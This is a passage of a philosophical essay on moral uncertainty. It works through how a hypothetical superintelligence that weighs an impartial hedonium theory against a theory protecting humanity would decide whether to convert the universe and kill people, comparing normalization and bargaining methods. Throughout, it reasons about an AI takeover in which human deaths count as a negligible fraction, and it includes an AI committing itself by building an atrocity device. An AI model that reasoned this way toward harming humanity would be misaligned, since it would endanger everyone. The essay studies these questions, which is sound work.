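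The atrocity probably wouldn't be so much rarer than conversion. If an option's weight is the probability that it will be available, the two weights should be similar, because an AI that can turn galaxies into euphoric minds can probably also fill them with people and kill them. Both shares then grow by the same factor, and variance normalization leads to the same verdict as range normalization. Humanity gets extra protection only if the measure assigns mass killing a much lower probability of being available than mass conversion, and nothing about the AI's technology justifies that difference.

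### What a reserve costs in delay

So far, the AI's only loss from a reserve has been the matter inside it. But keeping people alive may also slow the AI's expansion, because it has to work around them or build them shelters. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could ultimately reach. Preserving Earth would use more resources than sheltering people, though probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might use only about a trillionth. The essay counts this as survival only if the people consent or would be fine with it on reflection.

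These estimates fit the earlier figure of about three galaxies becoming unreachable each year. On that figure, a year's delay loses three times as much as giving up the Milky Way. Giving up one star system loses as much as a delay of about 20 microseconds, so nearly all the loss from a small reserve comes from delay.

If only humanity matters on the protective theory, this hardly affects the result. A year's delay and the loss of the Milky Way together mean four fewer galaxies. With the same weights as before, humanity is then spared if the credence in the protective theory is at least about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ under range normalization, or about one in 10,000 under variance normalization.

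If every rights-holder counts, whether humanity is spared can depend on how long a delay the AI would accept. In the row of the last table where the atrocity kills 10³⁰, the AI saves a star system under both methods. Under range normalization, humanity's share justifies a delay of at most about two milliseconds, so in practice the AI would not wait. Under variance normalization, the AI would accept a delay of up to about 19 days, which might be long enough to get people into shelters.

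The loss from waiting looks very different in absolute terms. Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Astronomical Waste* that each second of delay in colonizing just the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, loses the potential for about 10²⁹ simulated human lives, or 10¹³ biological ones. Bostrom still concludes that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

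By the same reasoning, the impartial theory can itself favour waiting. A year's delay loses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total, so it is worthwhile if it raises the AI's chance of success by more than one in seven billion. There may be plenty to check first. For example, Baum and Owe mention that an AI told to maximize happiness might instead fill the universe with worthless smiley faces.

Once the AI has finished checking, it no longer has this reason to keep humanity alive. Baum and Owe also argue that a reserve would preserve something of value if the conversion proved worthless. This is a good reason on the protective theory but a very weak one on the impartial theory. If a galaxy of humans is worth 10⁻²¹ as much as a galaxy of successful hedonium, the AI would have to be almost certain of failure to keep the reserve for that reason alone.

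All of this assumes the impartial theory gives future pleasure the same weight as present pleasure. If it discounted the future by 2 percent a year, a year's delay would reduce the value of everything the AI could achieve by about 2 percent. Under range normalization, sparing humanity would then require a credence of about 2 percent in the protective theory, even if humanity were the only thing that mattered on that theory.

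### When the universe cannot be divided

The low thresholds for humanity's survival depend on the AI being able to keep almost everything that matters on each theory, which may be impossible for practical reasons. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that killing many people could make it easier for an AI to seize or keep power. Suppose that leaving humanity alive lowers the AI's chance of converting the universe by one percentage point. On the impartial theory, this is 200 million times as bad as giving up the Milky Way.

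Under range normalization, a protective theory on which only humanity matters would then need a credence of about 1 percent for humanity to be spared. Under variance normalization, it would need about 99.98 percent, because sparing humanity would mean a loss of 10,000 units on the other theories and a gain of only 2 on the protective one. Humanity is therefore in far more danger if sparing it carries a slight risk of human resistance than if sparing it means giving up an entire galaxy.

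The AI cannot avoid this by choosing at random. The expected choiceworthiness of a lottery between Leave and Convert is a weighted average of the two options' expected choiceworthiness, so it is never higher than that of the better option.

Some theories also leave little room for compromise. Baum and Owe discuss, but doubt, the view that the whole cosmos should remain in roughly its natural state. If every galaxy matters equally on this view, Reserve is almost as bad as Convert. The view's values are then the reverse of the impartial theory's, so with either method, whichever theory has the higher credence determines what happens to every galaxy.

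A reserve might also do harm out of proportion to its size. Forethought considers theories that cap the value of good things and count bad things separately. On some of these, a future spread across all 10²² stars would lose more than half its potential value if one star system's worth of resources went to bad things. An AI that took such a theory seriously might worry about suffering in a reserve where people live as they choose. If the reserve cost half the theory's range, the protective theory would need a credence of about a third to prevail, even if only humanity mattered on it. The AI could still offer a reserve without suffering, but it might have to restrict people's freedom to do so.

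### Whether a tiny fraction can be an immense loss

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström objects that fractions are irrelevant when the choice affects only the Milky Way, which might contain 10²⁴ thriving beings or, say, 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. The hedonium elsewhere does not excuse choosing the smaller number, just as the survival of more than seven billion other people does not excuse a murder. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve and admits that the argument from fractions might be tempting in practice, but doubts that acting on it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

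Häggström's objection succeeds if the AI is certain of the impartial theory, because the AI would then convert everything with or without normalization. It also succeeds if the two theories share a unit. Suppose that killing one person is as bad on the protective theory as losing a trillion happy lives is on the impartial theory. Killing eight billion people is then as bad as losing 8 × 10²¹ lives, which is negligible next to 10⁴⁵. With equal credences, each killing would have to be as bad as losing about 10³⁵ lives for the reserve to survive.

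Someone who normalizes can reply that the theories have no shared unit. The loss of 10⁴⁵ lives is immense compared with anything else that has happened on Earth, but that comparison is made within the impartial theory and doesn't establish how the loss compares with a wrong on the protective theory. Range normalization compares the two by their shares of what could be at stake on their respective theories, and the Milky Way's share is tiny.

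This seems a good answer to the claim that the number of lives settles the matter, but it doesn't address the analogy to murder. When every rights-holder counts, range normalization makes the deaths of eight billion people negligible because the AI could have killed 10⁵⁰. That is very close to the murderer's excuse, and someone who rejects that excuse can hardly use the same reasoning to count the Milky Way as a small loss.

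A similar dispute appears in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. One commenter objects that even if sparing Earth means giving up only a billionth of what the AI could reach, "it's still an entire galaxy", and that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. The essay's author replies that caring slightly about something can mean being willing to spend a small fraction of one's resources on it, however rich one is, or being willing to give up a fixed amount for it, which becomes a smaller fraction as one gets richer.

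Narrow range normalization makes an AI care about humanity in the first way. With a credence of one in a thousand in a protective theory on which only humanity matters, it would give up to 20 million of its 20 billion galaxies. A broad scale makes it care in the second way. On the earlier prior, the impartial theory had an expected range of 21 galaxies, so if humanity is at stake in every decision, the AI would give up at most about a fiftieth of one galaxy. It would convert most of the Milky Way but could spare the solar system if doing so delayed it by no more than about two and a half days.

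Forethought raises a problem for the first kind of scale. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If the scale depends on the best and worst futures within reach, this discovery would have reduced the weight of a theory like the impartial one by a factor of more than a billion, even in choices whose effects were already known. Forethought finds this absurd. In the hedonium case, it would make leaving the Milky Way unconverted acceptable because other galaxies exist, which Häggström denies.

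The reserve might not last under narrow normalization either. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that describing a good compromise is easier than making sure that neither side later tramples the other. Suppose the AI converts every galaxy except the Milky Way and then reconsiders. The only remaining decision is about the Milky Way, which now makes up the impartial theory's entire range instead of one part in 20 billion. An AI with 60 percent credence in the impartial theory would convert the Milky Way too, unless it had already made that impossible.

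## Checking the scale for inconsistency

An AI using a scale built from its options could spare the Milky Way and later convert it without learning anything about morality in between, because a change in its options changes the weight of each theory. Such a scale can lead to several inconsistencies of this kind. Some seem merely odd, but others leave the agent worse off according to every theory it takes seriously. These are harder to excuse because we can object to them without comparing theories.

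Within a single decision, range and variance normalization both multiply each theory's values by a fixed positive number, so an option that is better on every theory always has the higher total. Economists call this requirement the weak Pareto principle. A method can violate it if the weights change within one comparison. *Accounting for Context*, which lets an agent's credences vary with context, proves that such an agent can prefer an option that every theory ranks lower if two conditions hold. The context must be able to produce any pattern of credences, and whenever option A is worth more on one theory than option B is on another, some pattern must rank A above B. Narrow normalization keeps its weights fixed within a decision but changes them between decisions, so its failures appear only when several decisions are compared.

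### Values that change with the alternatives

Sepielli makes four objections to Lockhart's principle, the narrow form of range normalization. One is that the ranking of two acts wrongly comes to depend on which other acts are available, as it did when an atrocity the AI would never commit decided whether it harmed humanity. Another is that the principle assigns inconsistent values. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

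| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 10 | 0 | −90 |
| Theory 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If A and B are the only options, the gap between them is the whole range on both theories, so the principle treats the two gaps as equal. If C is also available, the gap is a tenth of the range on theory 1 but still the whole range on theory 2, so the principle treats theory 2's gap as ten times as large. Recalculating the variance for each decision has the same effect, except that adding C makes theory 2's gap count as about 11 times as large. Adding C doesn't change the value either theory assigns to A or B, so if there is a fact about how the two gaps compare, at least one of the principle's comparisons must be wrong.

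Someone who normalizes only to supply a missing scale can deny that there is such a fact. But this doesn't answer Sepielli's objection that the principle can lead to dominated courses of action, meaning ones that are worse than some available alternative. That objection is about what the agent ends up doing, so it applies whatever the numbers mean.

Sepielli's remaining objection is that the principle is arbitrary. Arguments from equal say are meant to answer this objection. He thinks the version that calculates the range over all conceivable situations also has serious flaws, and he offers no replacement.

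### Choices that run in a circle

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method of this type can recommend choices that go round in a circle. Their example has three theories and three options:

| | Theory R (credence 0.4) | Theory S (credence 0.3) | Theory T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent first chooses between A and B. B is better on R and T, and A is better on S. With only two options, a narrow method adds up the credence on each side, so B wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Between B and C, C is better on R and S and wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Between C and A, A is better on S and T and wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The agent therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

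When all three options are available, the agent can use the values in the table unchanged, since the three theories have the same range and the same variance. The totals are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so the agent picks C, but it would have picked A if B had been removed first. On a fixed scale that treats the three theories alike, the agent would use these totals in every choice and would always rank C above B and B above A. A fixed scale gives each option a single number, so the ranking cannot form a cycle unless a theory makes an option's own value depend on the alternatives, as in the rescue from the fire.

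Circles among pairs of options cannot arise if the agent has more than half its credence in one theory that is never indifferent, because that theory's ranking then determines the choice in every pair. They also cannot arise for an AI that takes only the impartial and protective theories seriously. But they may arise for an AI that spreads its credence over dozens of theories, as a thoughtful one presumably would.

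An agent whose preferences form a circle can end up worse off according to every theory. Suppose it starts with A, and each swap carries a small fee that every theory counts as a loss of 0.1. The agent pays to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A. It ends up with A again and is worse off by 0.3 on all three theories.

### Worse on every theory

MacAskill and colleagues doubt the force of such cases, suggesting that an agent can regulate its own choices to avoid the loss. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, thinks this reply fails if the agent does even minimal backward reasoning from its last choice to its first. He also has an argument against narrow normalization that doesn't involve a circle.

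Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and knows that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but doesn't know which. If the argument favours theory 1, the agent's credence in theory 1 will rise to 60 percent and it will face decision 1. If the argument favours theory 2, its credence in theory 2 will rise to 60 percent and it will face decision 2. Each decision offers a bold option and a safe one.

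| | Decision 1, bold | Decision 1, safe | Decision 2, bold | Decision 2, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

With only two options, range and variance normalization both follow the more probable theory. That is theory 1 in decision 1 and theory 2 in decision 2, and in each case the more probable theory favors the bold option. The agent therefore takes the bold option regardless of the paper's contents.

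Now consider what theory 1 implies about this policy before the agent reads the paper. If theory 1 is true, the argument is more likely to favour it, with a probability of 60 percent given the credences above. Always taking the bold option then has an expected value of

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

and always taking the safe option has a value of 4. The calculation for theory 2 is the same, with the decisions swapped. The agent can know in advance that its policy is worse than playing safe, whichever theory is true. The calculation never compares a unit of one theory with a unit of the other, so the agent cannot excuse itself by denying that the theories are comparable.

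In Gustafsson's second version of the case, a coin toss determines which decision the agent faces, so the stakes no longer depend on the news. The safe option is now worth 6 on both theories. In one decision, the bold option is worth 7 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2. In the other, these values are reversed. After reading the paper, the agent takes the bold option only when it is better on the theory that the paper supported. This policy has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, which is still less than the 6 from always playing safe.

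The problem also affects methods other than normalization. Gustafsson argues that if a method doesn't compare stakes across theories, there is little alternative to following the more probable theory when two theories disagree about two options, and that this alone leads to the dominated policy. An AI that expects to keep learning about ethics would regularly face such situations.

Broad normalization avoids this inconsistency. Suppose the agent's fixed scale gives the two theories equal units. In decision 1, the bold option has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and the safe option has 4, so the agent chooses the safe option. The agent also chooses the safe option in decision 2.

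Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids plans that are worse on every theory, even if the exchange rate between theories is wrong. If one unit of theory 1 counted for 100 units of theory 2, the agent would be bold in decision 1 and safe in decision 2, for an expected value of 4.6 on theory 1 and 2.8 on theory 2. This policy badly neglects theory 2, but it isn't worse on both theories than playing safe in both decisions. With a fixed exchange rate, an agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness at each step also maximizes one weighted sum of the theories' expected values over the whole series. A plan that is worse than another on every theory always has a lower sum, so the agent never follows it. Gustafsson suggests that maximizing expected choiceworthiness might be the best approach for this reason, even if the exchange rate is arbitrary.

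He is more critical of the particular rate that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose. He finds it implausible that what an agent should do now depends on the credences it started with, before any evidence, but he thinks using current credences instead would bring back the problems of the narrow form. He also cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that the measure over options is an ad hoc addition that its defenders need but do not justify. A measure based on the prior also does not fully repair narrow variance. It solves the problem of the ink colours, but a new option that is exactly as good as an existing one on every theory still adds weight and can change the result.

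The agent might instead normalize once over all the plans available at the start and keep that scale. This also avoids the dominated policy, but what the agent should do in decision 1 then depends partly on what it could have done in decision 2, which it can no longer reach. Gustafsson rejects this because he thinks options that are no longer available should be irrelevant.

That principle matters a great deal for the reserve. When the AI has converted every other galaxy and reconsiders the Milky Way, sparing the Milky Way looks like a small sacrifice only if the scale still reflects the galaxies already converted. A fixed exchange rate can protect the reserve without counting lost options, but only if the rate favoured keeping the reserve from the start.

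### News about the size of the universe

The AI's options can also change because it learns how much there is to affect, as astronomers did around the 1920s. In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use that discovery to argue against three scales. Each scale treats all theories as agreeing on the size of one gap, either between the worst future and the best, between extinction and the best, or between the worst and extinction. If a theory sets no limit on value, all three gaps grow with the size of the reachable universe.

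Suppose an agent has equal credence in the impartial theory and a bounded theory, on which a single galaxy could provide nearly the maximum value. An act would gain a millionth of a galaxy on the impartial theory and lose a hundred-millionth of the range on the bounded theory. If the agent believes that it could never affect more than one galaxy, the impartial theory outweighs the bounded theory by 100 to 1. If it then learns that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, the gain falls to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the impartial theory's range, while the bounded theory's range barely changes. The bounded theory now outweighs the impartial theory by 200 million to 1. Forethought finds such a shift absurd because the act's effects are the same in both cases.

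A scale fixed by the agent's prior doesn't change with the discovery, which removes the inconsistency over time. But even a small prior probability of a large universe can make the impartial theory irrelevant to small choices from the start. Suppose the prior assigns a probability of one in a thousand to 20 billion galaxies being within reach, and the remaining probability to only one. The expected range on the impartial theory is then about 20 million galaxies, and the bounded theory outweighs the impartial theory by 200,000 to 1, both before and after the discovery. For the impartial theory to prevail in this choice, the prior probability of the large universe would have to be below about one in 200 million.

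Forethought finds variance normalization over a fixed prior more plausible than the scales based on two outcomes, partly because it gives theories with unlimited value more influence over attempts to reach the best futures. But it doesn't give them more influence over small choices. If options worth 20 billion galaxies have a combined weight of one in a thousand and the other options have small stakes, the standard deviation is about 630 million galaxies, so a gain of a millionth of a galaxy shrinks even more than it did under range normalization. These theories gain influence in decisions about the large options, which are about 32 standard deviations above the rest.

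This is compatible with equal say if equal say concerns a theory's influence over all decisions taken together. If theories should also have reasonable influence over each kind of decision, the result looks like a failure, even though the scale did not change.

### Becoming more powerful

An agent can also gain options by becoming more capable, even if the universe and the agent's moral beliefs stay the same. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong and a commenter discuss this under the post *Synthesising divergent preferences*, which describes how an AI might combine one person's conflicting preferences. Armstrong tends to use a form of range normalization. This means estimating, for each preference, how well things would go by its standard if the person did their best to satisfy it, and how badly if they did their best to frustrate it. The difference becomes one unit. He grants that the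 method has no particularly nice properties, but thinks the alternatives don't either.

The commenter asks whether "best" means the best a human could realistically do or the best any agent could do. Armstrong first answers that either would work, and the commenter replies with the example of hedonium. An unlimited agent that cared only about total pleasure could fill the universe with hedonium, or with dolorium, its painful counterpart. A person might realistically influence one eight-billionth of the universe, so the unit would be 8 billion times as large for the unlimited agent. For a preference with steeply diminishing returns, the unit might be only 2 or 100 times as large. Switching between the two meanings of "best" therefore changes the relative weight of the two preferences by a factor of 80 million to 4 billion.

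Armstrong withdraws his first answer and settles on what the person could realistically do. The commenter objects that the result then depends on how capable the person is. An AI would extract different values from two people who differ only in ability, which the commenter says makes little sense.

Armstrong defends the dependence on available options. The unit is supposed to measure how much it matters, by the standard of a given preference, whether the person works for or against that preference. This matters enormously if the person is about to program a powerful AI, and the measurement should include that. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets the range similarly, as the amount a player representing one set of values would give up to take control of a decision from a nemesis with exactly opposed values. Control is worth more when the controller can do more. This interpretation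 doesn't apply to variance normalization, because variance depends on squared values.

The defence is right that power raises the stakes. A theory about pleasure implies that far more depends on the choices of an AI that can reach other galaxies than on those of one confined to a laboratory. But normalization divides by the range, so higher stakes make each unit of pleasure count for less. This makes sense if the aim is to divide control of the agent equally among its theories, since an equal share of control over a more powerful agent achieves more. It makes much less sense when a newly powerful agent faces the same small choice as before.

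Using the earlier numbers, suppose two AIs have the same beliefs and equal credence in the impartial and bounded theories. One can affect a single galaxy and the other can affect 20 billion, and each sets its scale by everything it could do. The first AI would accept the act that gains a millionth of a galaxy, and the second would refuse it. If the first AI gradually extended its reach, it would start refusing the act at about 100 galaxies, even if it had encountered no moral arguments along the way.

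The commenter also asks whether the AI should repeat the normalization as its knowledge improves. Armstrong says it should be done only once, at a specific time, because the process gives different answers at different times. The commenter thinks the near certainty of later regret suggests that something is wrong with the idea. Armstrong replies that any method based on differences in future expected value has this feature. One set of values might depend almost entirely on what happens in the next day, and another on whether the person repeats the same action every day for ten years. After two days, hardly anything is left at stake on the first set, so a new normalization would greatly magnify whatever remains. Armstrong says one could fix the scale at some idealized moment in the past, but somebody would still have to pick the moment. Using a fundamental prior settles that choice by fixing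 the scale before all evidence, but it is difficult to work out what that prior is.

### Choosing which options to open

An AI that designs its own tools has some control over which options it will have, and a narrow scale can give it reasons to manipulate them. In the earlier example, the AI had a credence of 0.6 in the impartial theory and 0.4 in the protective theory. It harmed humanity when its only options were A (spare humanity) and B (harm humanity), but spared humanity when an atrocity, E, was also possible.

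Suppose the AI must first decide whether to build the device that makes E possible. Building it would be slightly bad on both theories, with a loss of 1 on the impartial theory and 0.1 on the protective theory. Suppose also that the AI sets its present scale by all the plans it could carry out, including building the device and using it.

| Plan | Impartial theory | Protective theory |
|---|---|---|
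| Don't build, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Don't build, then B | 10 | 0 |
| Build, then A | −1 | 0.9 |
| Build, then B | 9 | −0.1 |
| Build, then E | −1,001 | −0.1 |

The possibility of E widens the impartial theory's range, so the AI currently favours sparing humanity. But it can predict that if it doesn't build the device, it will later rescale over A and B alone and choose B. If it does build the device, E will remain an option and it will choose A. After range normalization, building and then choosing A scores about 0.96, while not building and then choosing B scores about 0.64. Variance normalization with equal weights also ranks building and then choosing A higher.

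The AI therefore builds a device for committing an atrocity, with no intention of using it, to stop itself from later harming humanity. Sparing humanity without building the device would be better on both theories. The AI knowingly takes a dominated course of action of the kind Sepielli warned about. It could avoid this if it had a less wasteful way to bind itself.

In the other reversal example, where the protective theory had the higher credence and E was an extreme cruelty to humanity, the same reasoning works against humanity. With E on its present scale, the AI would favour B, the lesser harm. If the sacrifice were small enough, it would also acquire the means of cruelty to keep itself from later choosing to spare people.

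On a fixed scale, the device would have no such use, because the AI would think the same about A and B after the decision as it did before. The AI might have other reasons to extend its powers, but changing the weight it gives its own moral theories would no longer be one of them.

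## Other ways of weighing theories when options are vast

An agent can also fix a scale without a prior over options. Sometimes two theories agree about the value of something, as Susan's theories agreed about Anne's welfare. The agent can then use that shared value to set an exchange rate between the theories, and adding new options won't change it. Other proposals use no exchange rate and instead model a bargain between the theories. Few of the people who developed these methods had hedonium in mind, so the calculations that apply them to the AI are again illustrations.

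### Matching theories on a shared judgment

In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord call the first approach content-based. One of their examples pairs the total view with presentism, on which people who don't exist yet don't count. The two views seem to agree about what makes a life go well and disagree only about whose lives matter, so it is natural to give an extra year of happiness for someone alive today the same value on both. Giving ten future people a year each is then worth ten times that value on the total view and nothing on presentism.

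On a scale like this, theories that count everyone dominate as populations grow. Suppose an agent could add one person with a welfare of 10 to a population of n people whose average welfare is 50. On the total view, this gains 10, however large n is. On the average view, it loses 40/(n + 1), which is 0.4 when n is 99 and about 5 × 10⁻⁹ when n is 8 billion. So whatever the exchange rate, and however low the agent's credence in the total view, adding the person has the higher expected choiceworthiness once the population is large enough. Greaves and Ord call this overpowering.

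The result holds only if the exchange rate does not change with the size of the population. Range and variance normalization can violate this condition, because a larger population can mean a larger option set. Greaves and Ord say that overpowering is considerably harder under such methods, though still possible under some of them. Normalization can resist overpowering because it depends on the available options.

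Greaves and Ord give an example in which the future population is large enough for this to matter. They suppose that humanity can expect another million years with 7 billion people per century, or 70 trillion future lives. The present generation could give up 0.1 percent of its lifetime well-being to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. This would sacrifice the equivalent of 7 million whole lives for an expected gain of 700 million. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a view that counts only present people, so the total view prevails if it has more than about 1 percent as much credence. For settling 100,000 planets, the ratio is about 100 million to one, even if each has a tenth of Earth's population, half the quality of life and a lifespan of 200,000 years.

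These numbers are tiny compared with those a superintelligence would face. Suppose the AI compares its two theories by treating each killing as exactly as bad as the loss of one happy life. With equal credences, saving the Milky Way would require each killing to count as much as the loss of roughly 10³⁵ lives, and even a reserve of one star system would require about 2.5 × 10²³. Direct comparison avoids the inconsistency in normalization, because discovering new galaxies never changes how a killing weighs against a happy life, but it leaves humanity with almost no protection.

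Critical-level views can have an equally large effect in the opposite direction. They subtract a fixed amount, α, from each person's welfare before summing, so lives with welfare below α make the world worse. Greaves and Ord show that 40 percent credence in the total view and 10 percent in a critical-level view have the same effect as 50 percent in a single view with a critical level of α/5. If the AI planned to create enormous numbers of barely happy minds, this combined view could count each of them as a loss and outweigh any theory that favoured creating them. It would not count fewer, much happier minds as losses, so humanity's safety would depend on how many minds the AI divided the pleasure among.

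One might reject maximizing expected choiceworthiness because of overpowering. Greaves and Ord think this is sometimes right: a minuscule credence that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely good should not determine what anyone does. They consider their own cases more like buying home insurance, because an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1 percent credence in total or critical-level views, and because the recommendations to avoid extinction and settle space are not repugnant. In the hedonium case, credence in the impartial theory may well be substantial, but few recommendations are more repugnant than killing everyone. By Greaves and Ord's standards, then, conversion to hedonium is a stronger objection to the method than their own examples.

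Matching theories also requires choosing which judgment to match on. In Hedden's example, the average and total views agree in several places, and each point of agreement gives a different exchange rate. The difficulty is more basic for the impartial and protective theories. Someone who thinks killing violates a right may deny that it is at all comparable to failing to create a happy person. In that case, matching one killing with one lost life assumes what the agent needed to find out.

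### Three views and two gambles

Forethought works through an example in which the choice of scale changes the verdict. It splits credence equally among three utilitarian views. The first sets no limits on value, the second limits both how good and how bad things can be, and the third limits only how good they can be. Each view assigns values to four outcomes, with extinction set at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. One of the outcomes is a common-sense utopia, in which 100 billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives.

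| | Unlimited | Limited above and below | Limited above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The agent chooses between two gambles. The safety-focused option gives a 90 percent chance of the common-sense utopia, 5 percent of the best future and 5 percent of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70 percent chance of the best future, 20 percent of extinction and 10 percent of the worst future.

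If the agent uses the numbers unchanged, it treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally large on every view. The safety-focused option then has an expected value of 0.53, and the upside-focused option has an expected value of −333, because a 10 percent chance of −10,000 outweighs everything else.

Forethought instead proposes comparing the views in pairs. Suffering seems to be equally bad on the unlimited view and the view limited only above. To support this, Forethought imagines lowering the upper limit step by step until only suffering counts. Suffering is plausibly as bad on that extreme view as on ordinary utilitarianism, so it should be as bad on the views in between too. Setting the worst future at −10,000 on both views means multiplying the unlimited view's values by 10,000. Any given future between extinction and the upper limit seems to have the same value on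 the two limited views, so their values stay as they are. The best future is now worth 10,000 on the unlimited view and 1 on the other two, and the upside-focused option wins easily.

The next table gives the results for these scales and for range and variance normalization. Extinction is 0 in every row, and the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Scale | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
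|---|---|---|
| Equal gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Equal range | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Equal variance, four outcomes weighted equally | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Equal variance, worst future weighted 1% | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

Forethought reports that variance normalization puts the safety-focused option slightly ahead, but that option comes out behind when all four outcomes are weighted equally. Different weights would explain the discrepancy. Forethought's scale uses a prior over outcomes, detailed in a linked spreadsheet, and a reasonable prior would presumably give the worst feasible future little weight. If the other three outcomes share the remaining weight equally, the safety-focused option leads whenever the worst future's weight is below about 1.8 percent.

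The reason is the same one that gave rare options so much influence earlier. With equal weights, the worst future has a weight of 25 percent, and the view that is limited only above has a standard deviation of about 4,330. A 10 percent chance of the worst future then counts for only −0.23 on that view. At a weight of 1 percent, the standard deviation falls to about 995 and the same chance counts for about −1. At 0.1 percent, it counts for more than −3, and the upside-focused option becomes worse than extinction. So variance normalization can recommend either gamble, depending on the prior weight of the catastrophe, even though the catastrophe is described the same way in both gambles.

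Pairwise comparison avoids this sensitivity to weights, but it recommends accepting four times the risk of extinction, plus a one-in-ten chance of the worst feasible future, for a better chance of the best one. Because it fixes the value of each unit of suffering or happiness, a larger universe would increase the unlimited view's lead.

### Bargaining instead of adding

Nick Bostrom and others have suggested that an uncertain agent should decide as a parliament would. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. The suggestion leaves open what they would agree on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, set voting aside and use a formula based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. It requires a fallback, which is what happens if the delegates fail to agree. The agent considers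 only options that are at least as good as the fallback on every theory, and chooses the one that maximizes

(v₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (v₂(A) − d₂)^p₂

where d₁ is the value of the fallback on theory 1 and p₁ is the credence in that theory. Multiplying all of theory 1's values by 100 multiplies every one of these products by the same number, so the ranking of the options stays the same and the theories need no common unit.

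The Nash formula favours compromise because it multiplies gains instead of adding them, so an option that gains nothing on some theory scores zero. When credence is split between the impartial theory and its exact opposite, the view that every galaxy should stay in its natural state, normalization assigns every galaxy to the more probable theory. If the fallback is the worst outcome on each theory, the Nash formula instead divides the galaxies in proportion to credence.

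However, it rates a lottery just as highly. With 40 percent credence in the natural-state view, leaving 8 billion galaxies alone is as good as a 40 percent chance of leaving all of them alone. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this dubious. They point out that people who want to divide their donations between two causes would generally not be just as happy to toss a weighted coin and give everything to one. The difference between a guaranteed share and a chance of survival matters even more for humanity.

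Nash's solution satisfies a form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because removing an option that the agent would not have chosen makes no difference if the fallback stays fixed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the contrary suggestion that a party's best attainable outcome should matter, because it affects what the party can reasonably aspire to. The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replace Nash's condition with one that, roughly, prevents a party from losing out when its possibilities improve. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have obtained.

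In a small example of the contrast, two theories have equal credence, both assign the fallback a value of 0, and the AI can choose a lottery between options.

| | Impartial theory | Protective theory |
|---|---|---|
| Put humanity first | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 |
| Convert | 10 | 0 |
| Convert more (new option) | 14 | 0 |

Without the new option, both solutions choose the compromise, which achieves 70 percent of the best outcome on each theory. Adding the new option doesn't change Nash's solution, because mixing in any chance of it lowers the product. But the compromise now achieves only half of what is possible on the impartial theory. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution equalizes the theories' shares by including a one-in-six chance of the new option, so giving the AI a new way to destroy humanity makes humanity less safe. Each theory then gets about 58 percent of its best outcome.

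Nash's solution is independent of the new option only while that option stays unattractive. If converting more were worth a billion instead of 14, his solution would give it a probability of about one half. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, which is sensitive to aspirations, would give it about 41 percent, so humanity would be slightly safer with theirs in this case. Either way, humanity needs a better compromise, such as the reserve.

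### What happens if the theories cannot agree

When two people bargain, there is usually a fact about what happens if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say there is no such fact inside a single agent, so somebody has to choose a fallback. They consider the worst available value on each theory, a lottery that gives each theory's favourite option a probability equal to the credence in that theory, and doing nothing.

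For a superintelligence, this choice can decide whether humanity survives. Suppose again that the AI can leave everything as it is (Leave), convert everything except the Milky Way (Reserve) or convert everything (Convert). The AI has equal credence in the impartial theory and in a protective theory on which killing any one rights-holder is as bad as killing any other. It could also create and kill 10⁵⁰ rights-holders, though neither theory favours this.

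| Fallback | Nash's solution |
|---|---|
| Worst available value on each theory | Convert |
| Worst value on each theory, ignoring dominated options | Even chance of Reserve or Convert |
| Lottery between Leave and Convert | Reserve |
| Lottery between Reserve and Convert | Even chance of Reserve or Convert |
| Leave | Reserve |

In the first row, the atrocity sets the protective theory's fallback at 10⁵⁰ killings, so humanity loses for the same reason as under range normalization. The method can even be fanatical. Suppose the reserve is impossible and the worst atrocity is worse than killing everyone by a thousand times as much as killing everyone is worse than sparing them. If the protective theory's fallback is the worst atrocity and the impartial theory's is Leave, the AI would choose Convert even if it had 99 percent credence in the protective theory.

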